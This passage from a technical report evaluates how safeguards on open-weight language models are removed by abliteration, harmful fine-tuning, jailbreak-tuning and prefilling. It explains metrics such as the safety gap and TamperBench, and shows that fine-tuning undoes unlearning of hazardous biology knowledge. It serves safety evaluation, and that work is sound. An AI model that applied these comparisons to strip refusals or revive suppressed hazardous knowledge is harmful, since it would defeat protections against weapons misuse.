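An attacker could also reach lower refusal rates than Young did. Members of the public had already uploaded an edited Qwen3.8-27B that refused 1.4% of the prompts, while the best of his own versions refused 14.0%. A search for directions took a median of 18 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, and a search with ARA took 81 minutes, so testers can easily try several methods and run each several times.

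### How common modified models are

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 ready-made abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News. The report also cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that abliterated models on the site outnumber those whose safeguards people removed in other ways.

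Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which carries the Financial Times report, does not describe any independent check of either number. The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware. Weidmann said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called abliteration a known technical challenge for all open models.

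These are counts of uploads and downloads, and there are certainly fewer distinct models and users. Young alone, for example, published 41 edited versions of nine models.

### Prompts, sampling and tools

Some ways of getting more out of a model are borderline cases of modifying it. One is prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer, which is still an input-space attack.

At each step a model produces a probability for every token, and the sampling settings determine how the software picks one. Changing these settings is neither tampering nor an input-space attack, but it can change how often a model refuses. If a model begins a refusal with probability 90%, software that always picks the most likely token will get a refusal every time, while software that picks at random according to the probabilities will get something else in one attempt out of ten. The chance of at least one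 such answer in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Young used the same settings for all his models because refusal rates are so sensitive to them.

Adding tools through scaffolding isn't tampering either, because the weights stay the same and the model receives the tools' results as text. It is a form of capability elicitation, the attempt to get a model to perform as well as it can.

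Researchers disagree about what counts as modifying a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, counts prefilling and malicious system prompts (standing instructions that the software places before the user's message) as "training-free tampering", along with removing refusals from the activations. The paper tests three small models, including one that learned safety during pre-training and another with a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Both kinds of attack substantially increased harmful answers. The paper recommends testing prompts, activations and weights before release, because a user who runs a model at home may never need to train it to get harmful answers.

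Studies use "tampering" differently, so a tampering result in one may include attacks that another calls prompting. This matters when comparing studies but much less when estimating risk, which depends on what the attacker can access. Someone with the weights also controls the text, the sampling settings and the tools, and can combine all of these.

Arditi and colleagues tested abliterated models with and without their default system prompts. The Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it. Removing the prompt made little difference for the Qwen model of the same size. Anyone running an open-weight model can delete the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

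Whether prefilling or abliteration works better also varies by model. A few lines of prefilled text were enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that abliteration worked much better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On one set of requests, prefilling a fixed opening raised the rate of harmful answers only from 7% to 11%, while abliteration raised it to 97%. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a different set of requests, prefilling reached 37%, abliteration 59% and the two together 89%. The comparison favours abliteration, because Kuo and colleagues counted it as successful on a request if any of dozens of versions of the edit worked (up to 96 for the larger model), while prefilling had a single attempt with one generic text.

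## Telling refusal apart from inability

A model that scores low on a dangerous-capability test may be refusing the task or unable to do it, and the score alone does not show which. The difference is important for open-weight models because anyone with the weights can easily remove refusals, but would have to teach the model an ability it lacks. To tell the two apart, testers can remove the refusals and repeat the test. If the score rises sharply, the model could probably do the task all along. If the score stays low even though the refusals are gone and the model is otherwise undamaged, the model probably can't do the task.

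In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's open-weight model for programming, in versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They gave each version 70 pieces of safe Python code (20 web applications and 50 short snippets) and asked it to introduce SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. They then abliterated the models and repeated the requests, with three runs each time. Three automatic scanners checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything a scanner flagged.

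| Model and type of code | Refused before | Succeeded before | Refused after | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, web applications | 0% | 32% | 2% | 25% |
| 3B, snippets | 7% | 50% | 0% | 48% |
| 7B, web applications | 73% | 22% | 0% | 90% |
| 7B, snippets | 5% | 94% | 0% | 89% |
| 14B, web applications | 100% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| 14B, snippets | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

On the web applications, the smallest model scored highest before abliteration and the largest scored lowest. Afterwards, the two larger models both scored about 90%, and the smallest, a 3B model, was far behind. The 3B model had rarely refused, so there were few refusals for abliteration to remove. It failed because it lacked the ability to do the task. Sometimes it copied the safe code and added a comment, and sometimes it changed the wrong part of the program.

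The experiment covers one flaw, SQL injection, in one model family, and the researchers ran the models in a compressed form. Introductory courses explain this flaw, so the high success rates don't show that abliteration would unlock anything difficult. The comparison between the three model sizes is still convincing because all three received the same requests.

### The safety gap

The success rate on a set of tasks is the share the model attempts multiplied by its success rate on those attempts. The 7B model attempted 16 of its 60 web-application tasks (20 tasks, three runs) and succeeded at 13:

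16/60 × 13/16 = 13/60 ≈ 22%

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, similarly multiply a model's scores for willingness to answer dangerous requests and for weapons-related knowledge. They measure the two on separate sets of questions because they knew of no benchmark that grades answers to realistic dangerous requests against experts' answers. They would have preferred such a benchmark, but publishing one could help someone cause harm.

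For willingness, they use 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, which a language model wrote for the purpose, and an automatic judge decides whether the tested model complied. For knowledge, they use WMDP-Bio and score it by the probabilities of the answer letters, so even a model that would have refused gets a score for what it knows. They then calculate

effective dangerous capability = WMDP-Bio accuracy × compliance rate

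The safety gap is this value after someone removes the safeguards, minus the value before.

Suppose a model answers 70% of WMDP-Bio correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After abliteration, its accuracy is 68% and its compliance rate is 95%, which gives 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, about 0.61. The increase comes from compliance, since accuracy fell slightly.

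The accuracy figures include lucky guesses. A model that knew no biology would get about 25% on a four-option test by guessing, so if it answered every request, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Correcting for guessing lowers the invented model's accuracy to 60% before modification and about 57% after, and shrinks the gap to about 0.51.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 models after abliteration and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Multiplying their accuracy and compliance figures gives the following results for biology.

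| Llama model | As released | After abliteration | After harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1B | 0.57 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.56 × 0.67 = 0.38 | 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33 |
| 3.2, 3B | 0.66 × 0.03 = 0.02 | 0.66 × 0.85 = 0.56 | 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47 |
| 3.1, 8B | 0.73 × 0.00 = 0.00 | 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 |
| 3.3, 70B | 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 | 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.81 | 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64 |
| 3.1, 405B | 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03 | no usable version | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 |

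Accuracy hardly changed in any row, which is good evidence that Meta's refusal training had left the models' biology knowledge intact. Someone who tested only the released versions would have found little difference between the 1B and 405B models.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger, which is true overall but not at every step. With abliteration, the gap falls from 0.73 for the 8B model to 0.66 for the 70B model, because the released 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests. The value after removal rises with each increase in model size. But between the 1B and 8B models, more of that rise comes from compliance than from accuracy, so it partly reflects how well abliteration worked on each model.

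The gap measures how much the safeguards were holding back, not how dangerous the model is. GLM-5.2, which refused none of the tasks SaferAI set it, would have a gap near zero however capable it was. The gap can also be negative. The smallest Qwen2.5 model complied with 74% of the biology requests as released but only 51% after harmful fine-tuning, which also lowered its accuracy. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should look mainly at the value measured after the safeguards are removed.

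### When multiplying is justified

The product for the 7B coding model was exact because both factors came from the same tasks. The safety gap uses different questions to measure refusal and knowledge, so multiplying the factors assumes that WMDP-Bio accuracy equals the model's accuracy on dangerous requests, and that the model is equally likely to comply with a request whether or not it could answer it correctly.

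Suppose for now that the accuracy does carry over. Let a be the share of dangerous requests the model could answer correctly and c the share it complies with. The share that gets a correct answer must then lie between

max(0, a + c − 1) and min(a, c)

The product a × c always falls within this range. It is exactly right only if willingness and ability are unrelated.

For the invented model before abliteration, a = 0.70 and c = 0.05, so the true value lies between 0 and 0.05. Afterwards, a = 0.68 and c = 0.95, so it lies between 0.63 and 0.68. The gap is therefore between 0.58 and 0.68, not far from the 0.61 that multiplying gave. When a model complies with almost nothing or almost everything, the result depends little on which requests it complies with. The uncertainty is much greater at intermediate compliance rates. For the abliterated 1B Llama, with a = 0.56 and c = 0.67, the true value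 could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.56.

Carleo and colleagues' results are a small test of whether a model's willingness to do a task is related to its ability. Before abliteration, their 7B model attempted 16 of 60 web-application tasks and succeeded at 13. Afterwards, it succeeded at 54 of the 60. The tasks it had refused were apparently no harder than those it had attempted, though 16 attempts are too few to show much.

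The assumption that accuracy carries over is harder to defend, because picking one of four answers is easier than writing a correct set of instructions. There is also no way to calculate a limit on the resulting error. If the invented model could correctly answer only 20% of dangerous requests, its value after abliteration would be 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 instead of 0.646. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger for this reason.

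Compliance rates also depend on the questions, so a rate measured on one set of dangerous questions may not hold for another. The 7B coding model refused 73% of the requests about web applications but 5% of those about snippets, although the instruction was essentially the same.

To avoid handling dangerous answers, testers can train a model to refuse harmless questions, then bypass the refusals and grade its answers. Young cites an experiment like this, in which jailbreaks got past the refusals but cut the models' accuracy by up to 92%. In that case, multiplying the original accuracy by the new compliance rate would have greatly overstated the share of questions the jailbroken model answered correctly.

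The product is a reasonable way to compare versions of one model on the same questions, but it is not the probability that someone misusing the model gets a correct answer. An organisation that can keep its questions private does not need the product, because it can have experts grade the modified model's answers to the actual dangerous requests.

### Models that answer everything badly

Tampering can also damage a model so much that it answers every request but gives no useful answers. The compliance rate would make this look like a successful attack. A multiple-choice test may miss the damage too. After harmful fine-tuning, the 8B Llama model still scored 73% on WMDP-Bio, but the rated quality of its answers to 100 harmless trivia questions fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

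TamperBench, the toolkit from Hossain and colleagues, deals with this by limiting how much ability an attack may destroy. It measures harm with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. It measures general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam that covers 14 subjects and has ten options per question.

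The 21 models in the study had up to 8 billion parameters. For most of the nine attacks, an automated search tried 40 configurations on each model. The researchers discarded every configuration that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% in relative terms, then chose the most harmful one left. For example, a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5% after the attack.

Worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. It was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special hardening. In a smaller trial of larger models, harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so greater size offered no apparent protection.

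Hossain and colleagues also selected the most harmful configurations regardless of how much ability the models lost. Harmfulness scores generally rose, but some models were badly damaged. Full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Guessing gives 10%, so after correcting for guesses, the model went from knowing about 54% of the answers to about 9%. Someone who judged it only by its willingness to give detailed, confident answers would have thought it more dangerous than before.

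Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% also raised the scores, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. The choice of limit therefore affects how vulnerable a model appears. An attacker might accept a larger loss of general ability if the model stayed good at the one subject they needed.

MMLU-Pro scores do not show whether a modified model has lost dangerous abilities. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by that much too, but scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro. A model could therefore stay within the limit on MMLU-Pro losses and still lose much of its ability in biology. StrongREJECT doesn't reliably detect this loss either, because a specific and convincing answer can be wrong. TamperBench gives strong evidence that attackers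 can remove refusals while keeping general ability, but little evidence about how much dangerous ability is left.

In the study, small models' apparent resistance to tampering was mostly inability. Across the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average score of 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84. They refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time), but the smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

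A low score can also come from answers in the wrong format. One Llama model that researchers had hardened against tampering scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. It left out the answer letter in 22% of its responses, and the grading program marked these wrong. When a language model graded the same responses by their content, the score rose to 24%. Most of the loss was therefore real, but about a fifth of it came from the grading.

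### Jailbreak-tuning

The most severe attack in TamperBench was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. The attacker trains the model on harmful requests that all contain the same kind of jailbreak, paired with compliant answers, so the model learns to comply when a request contains that jailbreak. Hossain and colleagues took the method from earlier work by Murphy and colleagues, who mixed a few such examples into harmless data. Mixing helps an attacker get past the checks of a company that sells fine-tuning. Someone with the weights doesn't face those checks, so TamperBench used only harmful examples.

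The strongest of the three versions of jailbreak-tuning tested uses a jailbreak that puts helpfulness in conflict with the model's safety training. It produced the highest harmfulness score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. The other two versions averaged 0.79 and 0.76, both below ordinary fine-tuning.

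The lead is therefore small, and a tester who used only ordinary fine-tuning would have come close to the worst case on average. The result for embedding perturbation is less reliable. This attack seemed comparatively mild on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the researchers did not run the 40-configuration search on it because that would have taken too much compute. A search might have found a stronger version.

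### What abliteration does to ability

Abliteration cleanly separates refusal from inability only if the edit does not change the rest of the model. Otherwise testers will underestimate what the model can do.

Abliteration does little harm to a model's performance on simple questions. In Dombrowski and colleagues' Llama models, it changed WMDP-Bio accuracy by no more than one percentage point and the rated quality of trivia answers by no more than two. It did much less harm than fine-tuning.

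In Carleo and colleagues' experiment, damage from abliteration should be easiest to see in the three rows of the table where the model rarely refused to begin with. Abliteration had little to unlock there, so any change should mostly reflect side effects. Success fell from 32% to 25%, from 50% to 48%, and from 94% to 89%. Each change is within the variation between runs, but all three are declines. Across all the abliterated models, at least 93% of outputs were still valid Python, which shows that the models could write code but not that the programs worked.

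Removing the refusal direction seems to lower scores more on harder reasoning tasks. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports tests of four models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles. With two exceptions, removing the direction lowered the scores, typically by 5–30% in relative terms. The paper suggests that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general ability.

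These results are compatible with the small changes on WMDP-Bio. An earlier paper by Young, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), explains that mathematics is especially sensitive to damage because a small disturbance in one step can make the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, this falls to about 36%. Planning an experiment or developing an exploit also takes many steps, so tests of an abliterated model may understate the original model's ability at the tasks that matter most.

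The damage may also depend on the model family. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that abliteration left the broader reasoning of small Llama models largely intact but affected Gemma-2 and especially Qwen-2.5 more. But Dombrowski and colleagues found almost no loss in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Different tests or versions of the edit could explain the disagreement.

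Young limited how much an edit could change the model's first token, but found that this did not guarantee a small loss of ability. Testers therefore need to give the model harmless tasks before and after the edit, preferably ones as long and technical as the dangerous tasks.

Abliteration may change how a model behaves even if the model keeps its abilities. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with abliterated versions of each. Each of the four models made 5,400 predictions of whether a Polish share would rise or fall in the coming week, using the same briefing material. The original models never refused, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. The abliterated models still predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Gemma also became very slightly less confident, and Qwen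 clearly more confident.

Both abliterated models still followed the required answer format every time. None of the four models showed any skill at predicting share prices, so the experiment measures a change in judgement and cannot show whether abliteration removed ability. The paper is also a single-author draft that covers one kind of decision and edits from one publisher. But a dangerous-capability test in which the model acts on its own, such as a simulated break-in, involves many decisions under uncertainty, and a shift in optimism or confidence could raise or lower the score.

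Fafuła also found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated template, the file that sets how software formats messages for the model. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła threw out that run and repeated it with the original template. Anyone who tests a ready-made abliterated model without checking its template could mistake the effect of such an error for an effect of abliteration.

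## What tampering recovers from models trained to forget

Refusal training leaves a model's hazardous knowledge largely intact, whereas unlearning is meant to remove it. If unlearning works, someone who gets past the refusals still can't get the hazardous information from the model, so the developer has much less reason to worry about publishing the weights.

A model may score low after unlearning because the knowledge is gone, or because the training only made it hard to reach with ordinary prompts. Che and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by attacking 65 unlearned models with both prompts and tampering.

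### Eight ways to make a model forget

Most unlearning methods train the model on two sets of text at once. One is the forget set, here papers on hazardous biology, and the other is a retain set of ordinary text. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the quantity that training tries to minimise as

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The first term shrinks as the model gets worse at the hazardous text. The second grows if the model gets worse at everything else, and λ sets how much the second term counts.

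The methods differ mainly in the first term. Gradient Difference (GradDiff) simply rewards the model for predicting hazardous text badly. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations instead:

L_forget = ‖h(x) − c · u‖²

Here h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer when the model reads hazardous text x, u is a random direction, and c sets how far along u the target lies. Training moves the activations towards this meaningless target, so the later layers receive no useful information.

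Three more methods interfere with the activations. Representation Rerouting (RR) turns them at right angles to their original direction. Representation Noising (RepNoise) makes them resemble random noise. PullBack & proJect (PB&J) looks for projections that do the most damage on hazardous text and the least on other text. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) instead trains the model to write as if it knew nothing about the subject.

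The last two methods train the model to resist attacks. RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations during RMU. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to make the fine-tuning fail.

Che and colleagues applied all eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions at even intervals during each training run, for a total of 64 models. The 65th was a TAR model that the method's inventors had published.

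A model can get its WMDP-Bio score down to the 25% expected from guessing by forgetting everything, so the researchers also calculated an unlearning score:

U = (drop in WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25)

A score of 1 means that the model can only guess about hazardous biology but has kept all of its general ability. General ability is a weighted average of scores on three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice exams, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, which grades longer written answers, counts for half because it is the only one that shows whether the model can still write fluently.

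Without any attack, several unlearning methods look close to perfect. The best RR model's WMDP-Bio score fell from 0.70 to 0.26, while its general ability fell only from about 0.65 to 0.64. This gives it an unlearning score of (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 ≈ 0.96, the highest of any method. ELM reached 0.95, PB&J 0.85 and RMU 0.84.

### How much of the loss came back

The researchers then ran five input-space attacks and six tampering attacks on every model. Among the input-space attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to search for a string of tokens, BEAST searches for text to which the model assigns high probability, and PAIR has another language model propose and revise the text. The fifth is a preface the researchers wrote by hand. The tampering attacks were perturbing the embeddings, perturbing the hidden states, pruning, LoRA fine-tuning on harmless text, LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers,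 and full fine-tuning on biology papers.

Each prompt attack, like each perturbation, had to be the same for all questions, so that it could not supply the answer to any one of them. The text BEAST generated also went before the answer options, so that the options could not influence the search.

A useful way to compare the results is the share of the lost accuracy that an attack recovers:

share = (score after attack − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

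For RR, the best prompt attack recovers (0.28 − 0.26)/(0.70 − 0.26) = 0.02/0.44, or about 5%, of the score lost in training. The best tampering attack recovers 0.40/0.44, or about 91%. Correcting the scores for lucky guesses would not change these shares, because it multiplies every difference by the same factor.

The table shows four of the eight methods, using the version of each with the highest unlearning score. Fluency is the MT-Bench score on a scale from 0 to 1, measured before any attack. The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio and 0.78 for fluency.

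| Method | Fluency | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Loss recovered by prompts | Loss recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% |
| ELM | 0.76 | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | 102% |
| RR | 0.76 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| TAR | 0.12 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% |

The figure for ELM exceeds 100% because tampering raised the model's score one point above the original's. The four methods not in the table gave results similar to RR's, with tampering recovering 84% to 93% of the loss and prompts recovering 2% to 18%.

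A tester who could use only prompts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about RR. Its score of 28% corresponds to real knowledge of about 4% of the answers, and that gain may be partly luck because it is the best of five attempts. After tampering, the model knows about 55% of the answers, compared with 60% for the original model. ELM had almost the same unlearning score as RR, but prompts recovered much more from it, so the unlearning score was a poor predictor even of resistance to prompting.

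### Why TAR's resistance counts for little

TAR is the only method in the experiment that withstood tampering, but it badly damaged the model. The model's fluency score was 0.12, barely above the 0.10 that Che and colleagues give as the baseline for random output. TAR's unlearning score was 0.09, because general ability fell almost as much as knowledge of hazardous biology. Such a model would be of very little use to misusers or anyone else, so no developer would have a reason to publish it.

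The damage alone doesn't explain TAR's resistance to tampering, though. GradDiff left the model about equally incoherent, with a fluency score of 0.13, but tampering still raised its WMDP-Bio score from 25% to 67%. TAR's simulated attacks probably made the weights harder to retrain. However, the experiment gives no evidence that they can do so in a model that still works, and in later tests fine-tuning also overcame TAR's resistance.

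The TAR paper's text also describes a fine-tuning run that raised the score by more than 10 points, but the largest gain in its results table is 8 points. The conclusion would be the same with either figure.

### Recovery within a few steps

The paper's best-known claim is that 16 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning. Some of the listed runs took 25 or 50 steps, so "a few dozen" is a safer description of the experiment as a whole. Fine-tuning removed more than 30 points of protection from every unlearning method that left the model usable.

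A single training step on 64 passages from the non-hazardous biology papers raised WMDP-Bio scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A model that had been guessing could then answer about half of the questions. These passages are unlikely to have taught the model the answers, although longer runs on hazardous papers may have taught it some.

One explanation for the speed is the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, says that negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method that treats hazardous text as an example of what not to write, leaves the model at a sharp minimum. The forget loss there is low only for a very precise setting of the weights, so almost any small change, including one step of fine-tuning, moves the weights out of the minimum. If other methods do the same, then unlearning mostly adds easily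 undone suppression and leaves the knowledge in the model.

### Later tests and larger models

All the models in the experiment came from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the results might have been specific to that model. Later work has found the same weakness in other models, but nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of eight methods and eleven attacks on a much larger model.

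In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested RMU, ELM, RR and several other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted how many fine-tuning steps each model needed to score above 60% on WMDP-Bio. Their main addition was to vary the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. At the lowest rate, the RMU model reached only 56% after 510 steps, so a tester who stopped there might have called it robust. At every higher rate, the RMU, ELM and RR models passed 60% within about 20 to 40 steps on average. The TAR model took longer but also passed 60%.

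The study is not fully independent, because Rosati also worked on the earlier experiment. Some of the gain toward the 60% target may have been new learning rather than recovery, because the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B in the comparison started at 48% and passed 60% after similar training.

The largest model in these later tests is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Fan and colleagues applied RMU and NPO to it, then fine-tuned the resulting models on either hazardous biology texts or one of three unrelated tasks: school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

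| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After hazardous biology texts | After unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 79% | 32–36% |
| NPO | 36% | 69% | 53–70% |

Training on the biology texts defeated both methods, which is good evidence that the weakness isn't limited to small Llama models. Training on the unrelated tasks had almost no effect on RMU but undid most of NPO's unlearning.

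The RMU result conflicts with an earlier experiment described in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, in which fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. The two experiments used different models and different unrelated data, and either difference could explain the conflict. A tester therefore needs to try several kinds of harmless data to find out whether a safeguard survives benign customisation.

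Rounding the weights appears to be less of a threat here than earlier work suggested. Fan and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned Llama models to 4 bits each, and the WMDP-Bio scores stayed the same for NPO (28%) and fell by one point for RMU. In the same study, rounding did revive knowledge of specific books that NPO had suppressed, raising the score for that knowledge from 2 to 30 out of 100. Results on memorised books may therefore be a poor guide to results on hazardous knowledge, and vice versa.

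Newer papers report some progress. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a defence on Zephyr-7B, another small open-weight model. After relearning from 60 samples of the forget set, a model with ordinary NPO scored 63% on WMDP-Bio, while one with NPO and the new defence scored 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports lower scores after relearning, and compares models that had forgotten equally well beforehand. Otherwise, a method can appear to resist relearning only because it removed less to begin with. In both cases, the people proposing the defence ran the tests, and TAR also looked better in its developers' tests than in later ones.

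### From choosing answers to writing them

Che and colleagues measured recovery only by multiple-choice accuracy, as Fan and colleagues point out. Che's results therefore don't show whether a model that can again pick the right option can also explain the subject.

Fan and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had the models answer WMDP-Bio questions in their own words. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The original model succeeded on 70% of the questions. After unlearning, the success rate was 38% with ELM, 18% with RR, 16% with RMU, 2% with NPO and 0% with TAR.

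ELM had looked nearly perfect on multiple choice in the earlier experiment, but it left a good deal of knowledge that the model would write out without any attack. NPO scored low partly because it broke the model. In one example, the model answered a biology question by repeating a meaningless string. The Qwen model trained with NPO solved none of the school mathematics problems, while the RMU version solved 90%.

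After fine-tuning, the models' written answers improved along with their multiple-choice scores, so tampering restores more than the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. However, the judge checked only short factual answers, and none of these studies tested whether the recovered models could help with a long practical task.

### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues also claim that tampering results can help forecast how a model will hold up against new prompt attacks. This claim matters most for closed models. They had no undiscovered attacks to test, so they used known attacks as stand-ins and checked whether tampering results forecast how models held up against those.

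They first looked at how much the eleven attacks have in common. Each of the 65 models has a list of eleven numbers, the rise in its WMDP-Bio score under each attack. If the models differed only in how weak they were against attacks in general, one number per model would be enough to reconstruct its list, whereas if the attacks were unrelated, it would take all eleven.

Principal component analysis measures where the data fall between these extremes. It finds the combination of attacks that explains the most variation between models, then the combination that explains the most of what is left, and so on. Three of these combinations, called components, explained 89% of the variation. With eleven unrelated attacks of equal spread, three components would explain about 27%.

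The first component mainly separates LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text behaved much like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, which would explain why the results of one attack can be used to predict those of another.

The 89% figure probably makes the attacks look more closely related than they would in general. The results of the five prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so they are close to being five versions of one attack. The models are not very varied either, since most are stages of the same eight training runs. If all eight stages of each run had behaved alike, these models would have produced only eight distinct lists of results to explain.

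The clearest evidence for the second claim is that the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's private attack on 60 of them.

Fine-tuning results can also greatly overstate the danger from prompts. On the best RR model, the strongest tampering attack reached 66% and the strongest prompt 28%. If a company keeps its weights private and uses the 66% to forecast what customers could extract, its forecast will be 38 points higher than anything the known prompts achieved. The 66% doesn't overstate the danger for an open-weight model, because attackers can fine-tune it too.

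To get closer forecasts, the researchers fitted a linear regression. Its predictions were modestly better with tampering attacks among its four inputs (a correlation of 0.83 with the actual results, against 0.77 without). They left out all the models made with one unlearning method, fitted the regression to the rest, and predicted the results for the models left out, much as a tester would have to do with a model trained in an unfamiliar way. They also left out each prompt attack in turn, so that the regression could not use the attack it was meant to predict.

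Squaring the two correlations gives the share of the variation that the forecasts account for, which rose from about 59% to 69%. Part of that improvement may be luck, because the researchers report the best-performing set of attacks in each case. There are 5 ways to choose four attacks from the five remaining prompt attacks, but 330 ways once the six tampering attacks are added. The larger pool gives more chances for some set to fit well by accident, and its best result can't be worse because it includes all the prompt-only sets.

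Che and colleagues argue that the true benefit is probably larger than their figures suggest. The two most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, work in similar ways, and their results have a correlation of 0.88. When the researchers left one out, they could often still use the other to predict its results. A new attack in the real world may not be so similar to any attack a tester already knows, and tampering results would then add more. Both points are reasonable, and we can't tell from the data which effect is bigger. When the researchers predicted the average prompt attack instead of the worst, tampering results did not consistently help.

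### Why fine-tuning results are not an upper bound

The result of 64 out of 65 does not guarantee that a model's score after fine-tuning is an upper limit on what prompts can achieve, because the experiment compared only a few fine-tuning runs with a few prompt attacks.

One model was an exception to this pattern under the public attacks, and five were under the private one. The original Llama, which is not among the 65, also scored higher with the best prompt than with the best tampering. The 64 successes are weaker evidence than 64 independent results would be, because the models come from only eight methods.

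A more serious exception comes from the researchers' second experiment, on refusals. They ran the same eleven attacks on nine existing variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight designed to refuse harmful requests and one designed to comply with everything. Fine-tuning again did better than the best of the five prompt attacks on every variant except the one designed to comply. But when the researchers added Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs, fine-tuning no longer tended to do better. Treating the fine-tuning results as an upper bound on what prompt attacks could achieve would therefore have been a mistake.

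Tampering results correlated well with Cascade's, so they still had some predictive value. They showed no clear correlation with results from the five ordinary prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to establish or rule out a moderate correlation.

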